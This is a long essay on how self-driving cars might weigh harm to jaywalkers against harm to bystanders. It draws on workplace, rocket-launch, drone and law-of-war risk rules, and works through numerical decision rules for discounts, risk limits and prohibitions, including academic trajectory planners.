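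Philosophers can't ignore such evidence, though, because they rely on intuitions too. Thomson's picnicker and Voorhoeve's Curious are persuasive only if readers share the author's reaction, and a philosopher's sense of what most people think may be wrong. Anyone who defends an absolute ban on entering occupied sidewalks as common sense has to explain why 85 percent of drivers in Osnabrück broke it to save one extra person. The four-second limit or the slow car might explain it, but Kallioinen and colleagues' participants, who could compare both outcomes, mostly made the same choice.

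A pedestrian's claim still doesn't depend on what most people prefer, so the fact that 53.1 percent would spare pedestrians who cross legally doesn't by itself weaken the claims of those who cross on red. Officials can learn from surveys how many people will object to a rule, but someone who could be hit under that rule is entitled to a reason beyond other people's preferences.

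## Safety rules that already separate participants from the public

Regulators have to decide how much danger an operator may impose on different people, even without agreement about whose claim is stronger. Several have set different rules for participants in a dangerous activity and for everyone else. Most of these rules limit risk in advance and don't cover forced choices, but they show what officials accept as evidence that someone has taken on a risk, and how much difference they think that should make.

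### Workers and the public

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) sets the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public exposed to a large industrial plant. It adopts a stricter benchmark for the public of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear stations. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangers from work, published the report after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station recommended that it state what risks are tolerable.

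HSE gave its reason for the gap when it explained the legal limits on radiation, then 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for the public. It said that workers know the risks they run and "have some choices in the matter", while the public can't choose whether to be exposed. It added that the public includes groups who are especially susceptible. Susceptibility doesn't depend on whether people accept a risk, so it would justify some gap even if nobody had chosen their job.

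Having "some choices" is a low standard. The man who held the drill under the crane in *Smith v Baker* had some choice too, but the House of Lords found no evidence that he had agreed to the danger. HSE can use a lower standard because a higher risk limit doesn't cancel a worker's claim to compensation, and the employer must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The figures rest on judgement. HSE took 1 in 1,000 as roughly the highest risk that large groups of workers, such as coalface workers and roofers, ordinarily accept. Only fishermen and some small groups, including divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks. HSE thought the public's limit should clearly be at least ten times lower, and observed that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in traffic. The worker limit shares a weakness with Starr's method, since the risks people put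 up with at work may only show which jobs they could get. Even so, HSE's ratio of ten is far below Starr's ratio of a thousand.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* acknowledges that these limits seldom decide anything in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate at work in farming, forestry and related industries was 1 in 12,984, which is below even the limit for the public. HSE regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both workers and the public. Between that level and the upper limit, companies have to compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. For its own cost-benefit analyses, HSE used a single benchmark of about £1 million for preventing a death, and raised it for risks that people particularly dread. Workers therefore have a higher limit on risk than the public, but this doesn't reduce the value of preventing their deaths when an employer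 decides whether to buy a precaution such as a guard rail.

### Rocket launches

For each launch, the American rules in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limit both the expected number of casualties in a whole group and the chance that any one person becomes a casualty.

| Limit per launch | Public | Neighbouring operations personnel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties in the group | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
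| Chance of casualty for one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Neighbouring operations personnel are people at the launch site or an adjacent one who aren't working on the launch. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposal *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (Federal Register, 2019) classed them as members of the public. They have safety, security or other critical tasks at the site and receive notice of the launch, but their individual consent isn't required.

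The tenfold ratio matters less than it appears to, because the group limit often takes effect first. At most 20 neighbouring workers can each face the maximum individual risk, since together they use up the group's whole allowance (20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002). If 200 workers are equally exposed, each can face at most one in a million, the same as the individual limit for the public.

The two groups also have separate limits, so an operator can't make up for exceeding one by staying below the other. Suppose one flight path would produce 0.00009 expected casualties among the public and 0.0001 among neighbouring workers, while a second would produce 0.00011 among the public and none among the workers. The second path has fewer expected casualties overall, 0.00011 instead of 0.00019, but the operator may not use it because it exceeds the public limit. A rule that added the two groups' casualties together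 but gave less weight to the workers' could favour the second path. With a weight of 0.5 on the workers' casualties, the first path would score 0.00014 and the second 0.00011.

The launch rules also cover an emergency that resembles a forced choice. If a rocket strays off course, its flight safety system may have to end the flight, and the debris can fall on people who would otherwise have been safe. A neighbouring section of the eCFR requires operators to design the limits that trigger an abort to avoid any abort that would pose a greater collective risk to the public in uncontrolled areas than letting the rocket fly on. This comes close to minimising expected harm, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the people under the original path and the people under the new one.

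### Who is involved in a drone flight

European drone law protects "uninvolved persons". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines them as people who aren't participating in the drone operation or aren't aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A person therefore counts as involved only if she both participates and knows the instructions and precautions.

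According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?* (2020), a person involved in a drone operation has explicitly consented, for instance to the drone flying over her, and has received instructions for an emergency. She must also be free to watch the drone and get out of its way. A notice on a concert ticket isn't enough, because the operator needs each person's individual consent and must make sure she understands the risk.

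Under EASA's requirement to pay attention, a lighting technician at an outdoor concert is uninvolved while she is busy with a spotlight, even if she agreed to the drone flight and listened to the briefing. A driver under the drone's path is also uninvolved, because the drone could distract him and cause a crash without touching the car. EASA considers whether people can protect themselves as well as whether they agreed. This fits Scanlon's view that a choice matters because of the protection it gives, but fits poorly with the Forfeiture View, which implies that the technician gave up her complaint when she consented.

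The regulation divides low-risk flights into three sub-categories with different restrictions on flying over or near uninvolved people, as Imibo's *Regulation 2019/947* summarises. Pilots of the lightest drones may pass over an uninvolved person but never over a crowd. Pilots of heavier models must normally keep at least 30 metres horizontally from uninvolved people, or fly where they expect to endanger none. Crowds get extra protection because people in them can't escape. EASA's *What is an ‘assembly of people’?* defines a crowd as people too tightly packed to move away freely, without setting a minimum number.

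The main American rule for small drones, section 107.39 of the federal aviation regulations, depends on a person's role instead. A pilot may fly over people directly participating in the operation, meaning the pilot, an observer or another person needed for the flight's safety. Anyone else must be under a suitable roof or in a stationary vehicle, unless the drone meets separate safety requirements for flying over people. A wedding guest who agrees to be filmed from above could become involved under the European rule if she were briefed and kept watching the drone, but her agreement alone wouldn't make her a participant under the American one.

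Under the European test, everyone outside the car in the sidewalk case would count as uninvolved, including the two people who crossed on red. Those two never gave consent or received instructions from the car's operator, and one of them may have been looking at a phone.

### Munitions workers in the Law of War Manual

Under the law of war's rule of proportionality, commanders must refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian losses that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The US Defense Department's first Law of War Manual, published in June 2015, said that harm to some people wouldn't count against an attack under this rule, including workers who knowingly placed themselves in or on a military target, such as a munitions factory. Just Security's *Defense Dept Law of War Manual and Its Unintended Readings* recounts that the manual "deemed"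 them "to have assumed the risk of incidental harm".

If an attack on a factory would kill 60 workers and 5 people walking past, a commander following the 2015 text would weigh 5 deaths, rather than 65, against the military advantage.

The law professors Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman criticized the passage in 2016. Lederman warned that it could make the proportionality rule almost meaningless, because roads, bridges and apartment buildings, not just factories, can become military targets depending on how the enemy uses them. People could then lose their protection by staying at home. Experts whom the Red Cross convened that June, some of them from national armed forces, also disagreed with the manual.

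In November 2016 the department's general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, announced a compromise. Commanders would have to count these workers, but could consider the workers' choice to support military operations. Critics objected that commanders could still discount the workers' deaths. With a weight of 0.5, the 60 workers in the example would count as 30, and the commander would weigh 35 deaths. Janina Dill, a scholar of the laws of war, replied that a civilian either counts as one civilian or is herself a lawful target, and that factory work isn't a milder form of fighting. Hathaway, Lederman and Michael Schmitt traced the idea to a commentary on the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, and found that the commentary cited no state practice in support.

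The text that the U.S. Department of Defense issued in December 2016 omits O'Connor's factor. It says that those planning an attack "must consider such workers" and take feasible precautions to protect them, provided the workers aren't taking a direct part in hostilities. Just Security concluded that the department had decided against the discount. But the new passage still says that the workers "assume a certain risk of injury", and a footnote quotes the old commentary. Officials explained at a briefing that the footnotes don't state the department's view of the law, but they didn't put this in the manual, so a military lawyer could easily miss it. In 2023 the department announced a third update, which mainly concerned the duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

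The reversal is good evidence that presence is a poor basis for inferring consent. A woman who takes a job in a munitions factory probably knows that an enemy might bomb it, but she may have had no other work available, and she has made no agreement with the enemy. The attacker would also benefit from inferring her consent. The same problem arises if a carmaker infers consent from someone standing in a road, since people have to cross roads just as they have to live in buildings.

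A worker's choice might still matter. Dieter Fleck, who edits a standard handbook on the law of war, wrote in 2021 that it was still unsettled whether harm to civilians working in military targets should weigh less. He thought military practicality might favour a lower weight, but that this could create serious ethical difficulties. Yet although the department had strong reasons to want a more permissive rule, it dropped the exclusion 18 months after publishing the manual and left the discount out of its main text.

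### Germany's rules for automated cars

The rule against sacrificing "non-involved parties" comes from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a code of 20 rules published by the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure. A commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives wrote the code. The rule also forbids distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that the code consists only of recommendations.

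The commission didn't define "non-involved". The rule applies to parties involved in generating the risks of mobility, and the commission returned to it when discussing whether a car should protect its own occupants. It held that nobody has to sacrifice herself for others merely because she is using a car, but that people involved in these risks must not sacrifice those who aren't. On a narrow reading, the rule only prevents a car from saving its passengers by driving at a bystander, so it wouldn't settle the sidewalk case, where the car has to choose between people who are all outside it. On a broader reading, it protects the pedestrian on the sidewalk from any swerve, provided that walking there doesn't count as being involved in traffic.

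The commission's reasoning about the number of victims supports the broader protection. The commission thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally, and compared it with compulsory vaccination, where nobody knows in advance who will suffer a side effect. A rule that steers cars onto sidewalks doesn't meet this condition, because people who mostly walk gain less from it than people who mostly drive, and may be worse off. The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger.

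Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of the code binding. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the code's protection of non-involved parties, which remains only a recommendation.

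A ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't obviously forbid weighing what people did or where they were, but it makes a rule that gives careless people less protection much harder to design. A fair rule would have to exempt a four-year-old who chases his ball into the road, which means treating him differently from an adult because of his age. Designers in Germany would have to either hold the child responsible or risk breaking the ban. Giving extra protection to everyone on a sidewalk avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who they are.

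Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to driving as a whole, and the Act doesn't set separate limits for passengers and people outside the car.

### Briefing, pay, location and conduct

| Rule | What gives a person less protection | What changes |
|---|---|---|
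| European drone rules | Individual consent, a briefing and attention to the drone | The drone may fly over her |
| American drone rule | A role in the flight | The drone may fly over her |
| American launch rules | Critical work at the site, with notice of the launch | Higher risk limits |
| HSE's limits | Work with known risks and some choice | A higher risk limit |
| Law of War Manual, 2015 | Knowingly working in or on a military target | Her death doesn't count against an attack |

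The 2015 manual took away the most protection on some of the weakest evidence, and its rule is the only one in the table that has been withdrawn. EASA demands the strongest evidence, although an involved person loses only her protection against a drone passing overhead. Nothing in the definition would allow the pilot to give her injury less weight if the drone fell toward her.

Most of these rules depend partly on location, but the ones that have lasted also require something else. A person at a launch site counts as a participant only if they have a task there and notice of the launch. Pay isn't decisive. HSE mentions it as one of the benefits for which people accept risk, but justifies the higher limit for workers by what they know and can choose.

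None of these rules reduces protection because someone behaved badly. A man who sneaks past a roadblock to watch a launch is still a member of the public, and a woman who ignores a sign and walks under a drone has still not consented to the flight. Operators are expected to keep such people out, or to stop if they get in. The rules give little support for counting harm to jaywalkers less, which would have to be justified by their responsibility for the danger rather than their acceptance of it.

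These rules give more support to a higher risk limit for passengers, whom a robotaxi company can warn and instruct before the journey starts. The company would have to do this properly, though. EASA rejects a notice on a concert ticket, and a paragraph in the app's terms and conditions is hardly better.

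## Ways to write the distinction into a machine's decision rule

Officials can take years to set a risk limit, but a car whose brakes are failing has about a second to pick a path. Its designers therefore have to express the protection they want to give people as a formula that the car can compute from its estimates.

Suppose the car in the sidewalk case still has some braking power, so that it has a third option and nobody's death is certain. Its software estimates these risks of death:

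| Option | Each of the two people in the road | Person on the sidewalk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay in the lane | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B: swerve onto the sidewalk | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: brake along the kerb | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

### A discount, a limit and a prohibition

A car that simply minimises expected deaths would choose C, or B if it couldn't brake along the kerb.

With a discount, the car gives the people in the road a weight *w* below 1 and minimises

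*w* × (total risk to people in the road) + (total risk to people on the sidewalk).

Option A then scores 0.6*w*, B scores 0.4, and C scores 0.05 + 0.2*w*. A scores lower than B whenever *w* is below two-thirds, so even a fairly mild discount keeps the car in its lane if A and B are its only options. But A scores lower than C only if *w* is below 0.125. Designers who favour weights of 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore both choose C if the car can still brake, although they would disagree if it can only stay or swerve.

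To apply a risk limit, the car discards every option that gives an uninvolved person a risk above the limit, then chooses the remaining option with the fewest expected deaths. If only the person on the sidewalk counts as uninvolved and the limit is 0.1, the car discards B and chooses C.

A full prohibition sets the limit at zero. The car rules out B and also C, because C gives the person on the sidewalk a 5 percent risk. That leaves A, which has 0.35 more expected deaths than C, or 35 more in every hundred such emergencies.

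| Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | B | C |
| Weight of 0.5 on people in the road | A | C |
| Limit of 0.1 for the person on the sidewalk | A | C |
| Prohibition on any risk to her | A | A |

A ban on imposing any risk at all would be too strict, since even a car that drives past a pedestrian at 30 km/h on a dry road might burst a tyre and hit her. Designers could instead forbid the car to drive onto an occupied sidewalk. This rule would permit C if the car plans to stay on the road and the 5 percent is only its chance of sliding over the kerb. But it would also permit a planned path along the road with a 40 percent chance of sliding over the kerb, so the rule needs a risk limit as well.

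### Lawlor's safe spaces

The philosopher Rob Lawlor defends a near-total prohibition. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2021), he argues that a self-driving car should not swerve around people in its path if this puts anyone else at risk, even if a bystander is morally permitted to divert a trolley from five people toward one.

In Lawlor's main case, a woman runs across a road after correctly judging that she will clear the lane of an approaching car. Five friends follow her too late, and a seventh person stays on the sidewalk. The car can hit the five, swerve into the otherwise empty far lane and hit the woman, or swerve the other way and hit the person on the sidewalk. Lawlor expects readers to think that hitting the person on the sidewalk is by far the worst option. Yet if a trolley were heading for five people, with one person on a track to the left and one on a track to the right,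 it wouldn't seem to matter which way a bystander turned it.

Lawlor explains the difference by the rules of the road. Cars may cross into the opposite lane to overtake or get round a parked lorry, but the norm against driving onto a sidewalk at speed is far stronger. No such norm distinguishes one trolley track from another. He calls sidewalks, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands safe spaces, and extends the idea to anyone who isn't somewhere she shouldn't be. The woman in the far lane qualifies, because she had got out of the car's way and no traffic was coming. A passenger in a car that is driving lawfully also qualifies, so the car shouldn't go over a cliff to save five people who have run in front of it. Kauppinen would probably say the opposite about the passenger, at least if she had a reasonable alternative to using the car.

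The two also disagree about people who are in the road through no fault of their own. Lawlor imagines a gale that blows two pedestrians off the sidewalk while a third stays on it. Nobody is responsible for the danger, so on Kauppinen's account the car should save the larger number. Lawlor would still protect the third pedestrian, partly because a car can hardly tell whether someone stepped into the road, was pushed, or lost her footing.

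In another case, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and a car with a green light must hit the motorcycle or swerve into a cyclist in the cycle lane. The passenger did nothing wrong, so blame can't be the reason the car should stay on course. Lawlor instead appeals to responsibility in the sense of whose job something is, arguing that keeping the passenger safe was mainly the motorcyclist's job, while keeping out of the cycle lane is the car's. This seems right as a division of labour in ordinary traffic, but it is less clear that it should still determine what the car does after the motorcyclist has failed at her part and two lives are at stake.

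Lawlor allows the car to impose a negligible risk on someone in a safe space, so his rule amounts to a very low risk limit. He doesn't say how low, except that 1 percent is far too high. In his version of Nyholm and Smids's truck case, a car with five passengers has a 90 percent chance of a collision if it doesn't swerve, and a collision would give each passenger a 40 percent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian has a 1 percent chance of dying. Lawlor thinks the car should stay on course, even though that means 1.8 expected deaths (5 × 0.9 × 0.4) and swerving means 0.01.

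Lawlor supports this with the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, at a 1 percent risk of killing him. The surgeon may not do it, and Lawlor says his opponents must show why the car is different. They can reply, as with the survival lottery, that the surgeon has to use the man's body, whereas the car doesn't use the pedestrian's. Lawlor's limit is too strict to be plausible when one side has 180 times as many expected deaths as the other. It would also rule out option C, which carries a 5 percent risk.

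### A planner that counts responsibility

The research planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* shows how a discount could work in software that actually steers. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp developed it in Munich. It repeats four steps many times during a journey:

1. It samples many paths that the car could take from its present position and speed.
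2. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, and keeps the highest value reached along the path as that person's risk.
3. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner considers it only if no path meets the limit.
4. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level, follows the cheapest one for a single time step, and starts again.

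The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimates run from 0 to 1 and depend on speeds, masses, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They ignore age and gender. Mass matters because a collision changes the speed of the lighter party more. If a 1,600 kg car hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kg at 10 metres per second, the planner's formula puts the pedestrian's change in speed at about 9.5 metres per second and the car's at about 0.5.

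The cost of the risks on a path is

*b*B + *e*E + *m*M − *b*S.

B is the average risk across all road users, E is the average difference between any two people's risks, and M reflects the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Designers choose the weights *b*, *e* and *m*. S makes a risk count for less when the person facing it is responsible for it. The planner gives each person a responsibility value *r*, starting at 0, and multiplies her risk by 1 − *r* in the average. It keeps *r* below 1 because at 1 the average would ignore her risk.

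The preprint's equations appear to contain two errors. The last term of the cost repeats B where the text describes S, which would cancel the average risk completely. The equation for S also omits the division by the number of road users that makes B an average. With three road users, the equation as printed would give anyone with an *r* above one-third a negative weight, and the car could lower its cost by endangering that person. According to the text, the planner never raises a responsible person's risk without any benefit, so S must be an average too.

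A road user can become responsible in three ways. She may break a traffic rule. The planner detects this by mapping everywhere she could lawfully and physically go and checking whether the possible collision lies outside that area. She may drive a heavy vehicle, which gives her a small *r* however well she drives. Or she may have had more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. The preprint leaves open how much each violation should count.

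We can apply the formula to the worked example by assuming that *b* and *e* are both 1, that the car is empty, and that anyone it hits will die. M is then the same for every option and makes no difference. If nobody is responsible, the other terms are:

| Option | Average risk | Average difference in risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.117 |

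A and B tie exactly. B has the lower average risk, but it concentrates the risk on one person. If the two people in the road bore any responsibility, the car would choose A. If the car can brake along the kerb, it chooses C even when *r* is close to 1.

The term for differences in risk causes problems in other cases. Suppose one person in the road has a risk of 0.3 whatever the car does, and one person on the sidewalk has no risk. The two terms add up to 0.45 (0.15 + 0.3). If the car moves closer to the sidewalk and gives the second person a risk of 0.1, they add up to 0.4 (0.2 + 0.2). With these weights, the planner would endanger a bystander for nobody's benefit, just to make the risks less unequal. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner on related grounds. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*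 (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the critique as being that some of the principles are out of context and can directly oppose each other.

The planner also applies the responsibility term in cases where it should not. When some path meets the risk limit, the planner ranks paths by a combined score for risk, discomfort and delay. A jaywalker's lower weight therefore applies even when the car is only saving its passengers time, which is incompatible with treating people as having equal worth. When no path meets the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares only risks. Designers could remove the objection by applying the responsibility term only when no path meets the limit.

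The Munich researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, comparing it with a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. But the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The test is evidence that a car can protect vulnerable people with little added risk to its passengers, but it provides no evidence about how a discount for responsibility would work.

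### Later planners without a discount

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) borrow the Munich cost terms but drop responsibility. They trained a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties over many attempts. Its ethical cost combines the average risk, the differences in risk and the worst possible harm, and training tries to keep the expected total cost below a threshold. This is a kind of risk limit, but it applies to the program's driving as a whole rather than to each person, so a bystander could face a high risk in one emergency as long as such emergencies are rare.

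Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner takes into account how risky a manoeuvre looks to other road users as well as to the car. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may correctly predict that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver has no idea that it is coming. The planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car whose planner balanced its own perspective with everyone else's accepted 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than one whose planner used only its own. The risk to each other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3 percent.

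This protects people's predictive expectations, because the car takes more care around anyone it might surprise, but it doesn't protect their normative expectations. When the researchers set the others' uncertainty low, the car merged into a narrower gap. If a company's cars became known for pushing into narrow gaps, other drivers would predict this more accurately, and the planner would count the manoeuvre as less risky for them, even though they might still be entitled to more room.

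### Adjustable claims

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) presents ethical valence theory as a way to manage road users' competing claims to safety. The theory lets designers combine a discount, a limit and a prohibition. Every road user has a claim to safety, and a valence is a weight that strengthens or weakens it. A profile is the procedure the car uses to settle conflicts between claims. One profile, for instance, favours the person with the highest valence unless this puts the car's passenger at severe risk.

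In the utilitarian profile, the car minimises

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ,

where *h* is a person's expected harm and *w* is her valence. This is the discount formula again, except that everyone can have a different weight. Evans and colleagues suggest age groups, genders and types of road user as possible criteria for valences, although they warn against measuring popularity. Germany's law would forbid the first two, and a valence for pedestrians as a type would be the same for a woman on the sidewalk and a man crossing on red. To express the distinction between them, designers would have to base valences on where people are or what they did. The theory permits this, since it mentions liability among the factors that a valence can reflect.

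A profile inspired by the philosopher John Rawls gives uninvolved people more protection. The car must obey the traffic code even in an emergency and must not endanger uninvolved people. Evans and colleagues give the example of a strict ban on using the sidewalk. Among the remaining options, the car minimises the largest expected harm to any one person while keeping everyone else's expected harm below a danger threshold. If it can't keep harm below the threshold, the valences determine who has the strongest claim.

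In the worked example, the ban rules out B. The largest individual risk is 0.3 under A and 0.1 under C, so the car takes C and brakes along the kerb. This assumes that the ban covers driving on the sidewalk, not every risk to people there. The profile would give the same answer for any number of people in the road, because it uses only the largest individual risk.

The ban doesn't quite match the reasons for it. Evans and colleagues want to protect people who may be unaware of the danger and may not have chosen to get involved. That describes most people on a sidewalk, but also Kauppinen's lost marathon runners, who are in the road and not protected by the ban. The theory also applies valences in ordinary driving, where they affect how much distance the car keeps from each person. It therefore faces the same objection as the Munich planner if carelessness lowers anyone's weight.

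### Ranked rules

Designers can avoid weights by ranking rules. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has a measure of how badly the car violates it. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. Designers can also give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked, as they might with harm to animals and damage to property.

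The original rulebooks could judge a path only after the event, when everyone's movements were known. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts them for planning. Each rule gets a measure of risk, such as the expected violation or the worst case, and a threshold. The violation that counts is

max(risk − threshold, 0),

so all paths below the threshold are equally good under that rule, and less important rules can choose between them.

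Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a car travelling at 15 metres per second toward a group of pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. The car's first rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its second is to keep to the lane. Helping traffic flow and keeping passengers comfortable come last, with no ranking between them. Whatever the car does, there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone will enter the road. If it slows at all, there is a further 0.9 percent chance that someone will cross because they think it is giving way.

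Slowing gently raises the chance of a collision from 0.1 to 1 percent. The rule measures a collision by the square of the car's speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle braking. The expected violation therefore rises from 0.225 (0.001 × 225) to 1.75 (0.01 × 175). Stopping completely or moving one metre sideways would avoid any collision. If the designers tolerate a 0.1 percent chance of hitting someone, the car should drive on. If they don't, it should stop or move over, depending on how far they let it stray from its lane. The car's choice changes with the designers' tolerance for risk, even though the pedestrians are the same in every version.

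A rulebook for the worked example could first limit the risk to people on the sidewalk and then minimize expected deaths. With a threshold of 0.1, A and C both satisfy the first rule, and the car chooses C because it has fewer expected deaths. A designer can turn the risk limit into a full prohibition by lowering the threshold to 0, in which case the car chooses A.

Strict ranking has an unpleasant result when no path meets the threshold. Suppose one path gives the person on the sidewalk a 0.12 risk of death and endangers nobody else, while another gives her a 0.11 risk and gives ten people in the road a 0.5 risk each. The second path exceeds the threshold by less, so it ranks higher under the rulebook, even though it results in 5.11 expected deaths instead of 0.12. Ranking the two rules equally and adding up their violations would avoid this, but would require weights again.

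### Lives, transparency and sudden switches

The number of expected deaths a rule adds depends largely on how often the car has a moderate option such as C. When it does, only a prohibition or an extreme discount adds any deaths in the worked example; a mild discount or a moderate limit adds none. When the car can only stay or swerve, any rule that keeps it in its lane adds 0.2 expected deaths. If thirty schoolchildren each face a risk of 0.3, staying in the lane means 9 expected deaths. With a weight of 0.5, the car would swerve once there were three people in the road, but under a limit that protects only the sidewalk, it would never swerve.

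A ban on driving onto sidewalks is the easiest rule to explain, and a pedestrian can rely on it without understanding probabilities. A limit of one in ten is also easy to state, but nobody outside the company can tell whether a car has stayed within it without seeing the car's estimates. A weight is the hardest to understand, because 0.5 means little until someone works out what the car would do with it. Evans and colleagues suggest calibrating weights on a set of standard cases with agreed results. Companies could publish those cases, and the public would learn far more from them than from the weights.

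The rules also respond differently to small changes in an estimate. If the risk to the person on the sidewalk under C rises from 0.09 to 0.11, a car with a limit of 0.1 switches from C to A, and expected deaths rise from 0.29 to 0.6. A car with a weight of 0.5 on the people in the road would keep choosing C until that risk reached 0.2, when it would switch to A and expected deaths would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Small errors in the estimate therefore do more harm under a strict limit. A ban on entering sidewalks is instead sensitive to small changes in position, since a pedestrian loses its protection by putting one foot off the kerb.

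Designers could get most of the benefits by combining a risk limit for everyone with extra weight for people on the sidewalk. The car would first look for paths that give nobody a risk above 0.1 and choose among them by counting everyone equally. If there were none, it would compare the risks with a weight of 2.5 for the person on the sidewalk and 1 for people in the road. In the worked example, it would choose C. Without C, both remaining options would exceed the limit, and it would choose A because 0.6 is less than 0.4 × 2.5, but it would swerve if there were thirty children in the road.

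This works only because the limit also protects the people in the road. If it protected only the person on the sidewalk, staying in the lane would always satisfy it, and the car would never go on to compare one death with nine.

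## What a machine can know, and how people would respond

A car can give extra weight to people on the sidewalk using only their location, but discounting harm to people who knowingly entered danger also requires information about their minds and circumstances. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect a person's position and speed, the state of a traffic light, and sometimes which way the person is looking. Whether someone accepted a risk depends on what they knew, what else they could have done and whether they chose freely.

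| What the distinction depends on | What a car might observe | What the car might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she knew of the danger | Her signal was red and she was facing the traffic | She is short-sighted, or was looking at the wrong signal |
| Whether she had a reasonable alternative | There is a crosswalk 100 metres away | She can't walk that far |
| Whether she chose freely | She ran into the road alone | Somebody was chasing her, out of the cameras' view |

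### Kauppinen's objection and the Munich reply

Kauppinen argues that present and near-future cars can't follow his principles because they can't tell in time whether each person has acted recklessly. He thinks this requires "sophisticated mind-reading capabilities". People are fairly good at it. We honk at a cyclist who speeds into the road assuming that we will give way, but not at one who just didn't notice us. Kauppinen concludes that automated traffic would almost certainly save lives, but not necessarily "the right lives".

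He doesn't think this is a reason to keep self-driving cars off the road until they judge perfectly, since people make mistakes too. He suggests, as one compromise, having human drivers take over where collisions with people are likely. He admits this would probably cause more accidents overall. It also wouldn't work for a robotaxi, which has no driver.

Human drivers may have less of an advantage than Kauppinen thinks, because they have no more time than the car. In his examples, the drivers rely on visible clues. Ricky works out what the three friends are doing from their appearance and the time of year, and Billy recognises the lost marathon runners by their clothes.

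*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by researchers in Munich, accepts that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for his life, and that software may not be able to tell them apart. It argues that designers still have to work with the information a car can reasonably get, and that the risk of error shouldn't stop them from building ethical considerations into software.

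This is a good reply to anyone who wants to leave ethics out, since a car that only minimises expected deaths also relies on uncertain estimates. It is a less convincing defence of discounts for responsibility. If the car wrongly judges someone responsible, it takes protection away from a person who did nothing to lose it. Engineers can also use measurements to check and correct a car's speed estimates, but they can hardly check whether a pedestrian who died had noticed the signal.

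When Kauppinen wrote, test cars still occasionally confused red and green lights. AI models can now watch a video of a street and suggest why somebody is running. A car with such a model might read the number on a runner's shirt and look up the route of the marathon. This weakens Kauppinen's objection where the evidence is visible, but better reasoning can't supply evidence that the cameras didn't record.

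Even a simpler judgement about other people is still difficult. The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues published in 2026 needs an estimate of how well other road users can predict the car's movements. They describe models of this as in their infancy, and set the values by hand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep encountering situations they have no set response for.

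### How sure the car would have to be

A car could still apply a discount without being certain. Suppose its designers give a weight of 0.5 to harm to anyone who knowingly entered danger and a weight of 1 to harm to everyone else. If the car's confidence that the people in the road entered knowingly is *q*, the weight it should use is the average of the two:

0.5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.5*q*.

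At 80 percent confidence, for example, the weight is 0.6.

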